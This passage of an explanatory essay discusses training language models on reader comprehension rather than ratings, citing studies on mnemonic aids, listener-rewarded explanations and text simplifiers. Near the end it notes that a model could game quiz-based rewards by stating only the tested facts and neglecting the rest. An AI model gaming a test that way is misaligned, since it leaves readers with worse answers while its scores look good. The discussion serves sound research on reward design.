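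Using a plan isn't the same as understanding an explanation, so this is indirect evidence about audience fit. But the same problem could arise with the stroke answers. Suppose a reward model reproduces average ratings perfectly, and the correlation between ratings and comprehension across possible answers is 0.3. It would get 100% pairwise accuracy on a test labelled by ratings and about 60% on one labelled by comprehension. If the developer selects the best of 16 answers, then with normally distributed scores the chosen one has

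- a rating about 1.77 standard deviations above average
- comprehension about 0.3 × 1.77, or 0.53, standard deviations above average

Selecting responses by their ratings would still help readers in this example, but less than a third as much as selecting them by comprehension. Closing the gap requires different data rather than a better fit to the ratings.

### Test answers as a reward

The experiment closest to training on comprehension involved vocabulary learning. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a flashcard app for graduate admissions exams that gave students memory aids written by Llama 2. For example, a student might remember "benevolent" because it sounds like "benefit" and a boss who gives benefits is kind. Students rated the aids and compared pairs of them, and the app counted how many attempts each student needed to learn each word.

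Students' ratings and direct comparisons favored the same aid in 67.5% of pairs. Students learned more from the higher-rated aid in only 50.7% of pairs, and from the aid preferred in direct comparisons in 40.7%. The last figure comes from 59 pairs, too few to show that students prefer worse aids. Across individual students, the correlation between a rating and the number of attempts was −0.06, so students' ratings barely predicted which aids would work for them.

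The researchers combined ratings, comparisons and learning results into one estimate of each aid's effectiveness, then used the more and less effective aids to train the model with DPO. GPT-4 rated the new model's aids better in 29% of comparisons and the old model's better in 18%, and the rest were ties. But nobody tested whether students learned faster with the new aids. The researchers had checked GPT-4's ratings against students' preferences, which were a poor guide to learning, so the experiment can't show whether the learning data helped.

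A model can also take the test in place of a person. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to explain which of two images people prefer. A second model, the listener, receives the explanation without its final answer. The reward is

reward = format check + 0.5 × (1 if the answer is right) + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

where p is the probability that the listener gives to the right image. An explanation that takes the listener to 0.9 earns an extra 0.2, and one that leaves it at 0.5 or below earns nothing extra. This raised accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, including on unfamiliar data. The test is whether an explanation leads another model to the right choice, though, and not whether a person understands it.

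The same design could work for the child's stroke question, with a language model reading the answer and then taking a short quiz, but a capable model already knows what a haemorrhage is and would pass after reading either answer. Subtracting the score it gets without reading the text would remove credit for prior knowledge, but if that score is already 95%, it can rise by at most five points. Google's researchers avoided this problem by excluding people who had a background in the subject. A simulated reader would need a similar limit on its knowledge, and developers would have to check that it gets the same questions wrong as real children do.

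Existing automatic tests are of limited help in measuring what readers understood. Guo and colleagues tried QAEval, a question-answering test much like the one Qiu and colleagues used to measure accuracy. Its coefficient for predicting people's test scores was 0.039, about the same as for readers' ratings and too weak to rely on. Even so, it was the only one of ten automatic measures with a significant link to test scores in the stricter subset.

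A reward can improve readers' comprehension without including a comprehension test. To develop Google's simplifier, Guidroz and colleagues had one Gemini model rate readability from 1 to 10 and another look for lost, added or distorted information. A third rewrote the simplifier's prompt to raise the readability score minus the error score, and the researchers stopped after 824 rounds. People then understood the simplified texts better than the originals. However, the reward subtracted only 0.2 points for each missing claim, so one extra point of readability could make up for five missing claims.

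Other systems try to preserve the content but don't test readers. *RLDE* subtracts a penalty when an edit cuts a paragraph to less than 80% of its length or changes the meaning too much, as measured by the similarity of two text representations. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a learner's language level while keeping the core meaning. An edit can pass these checks and still leave out a sentence the reader needed.

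Testing human readers would provide the better evidence, but it costs money. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on their user study, which produced 4,388 uses of the plans, or about 90 cents each. That is affordable for checking a reward model but expensive for scoring every answer in a long training run. Developers could test readers on a sample of pairs and train the reward model on the results alongside ordinary preferences. They would need to vary the questions and keep them hidden from the language model, or it could learn to state the tested facts and neglect everything else. They would also need to choose questions that matter to the reader. For example, an 11-year-old who can explain why a burst tube harms the brain has understood the answer, even if they can't name the artery.
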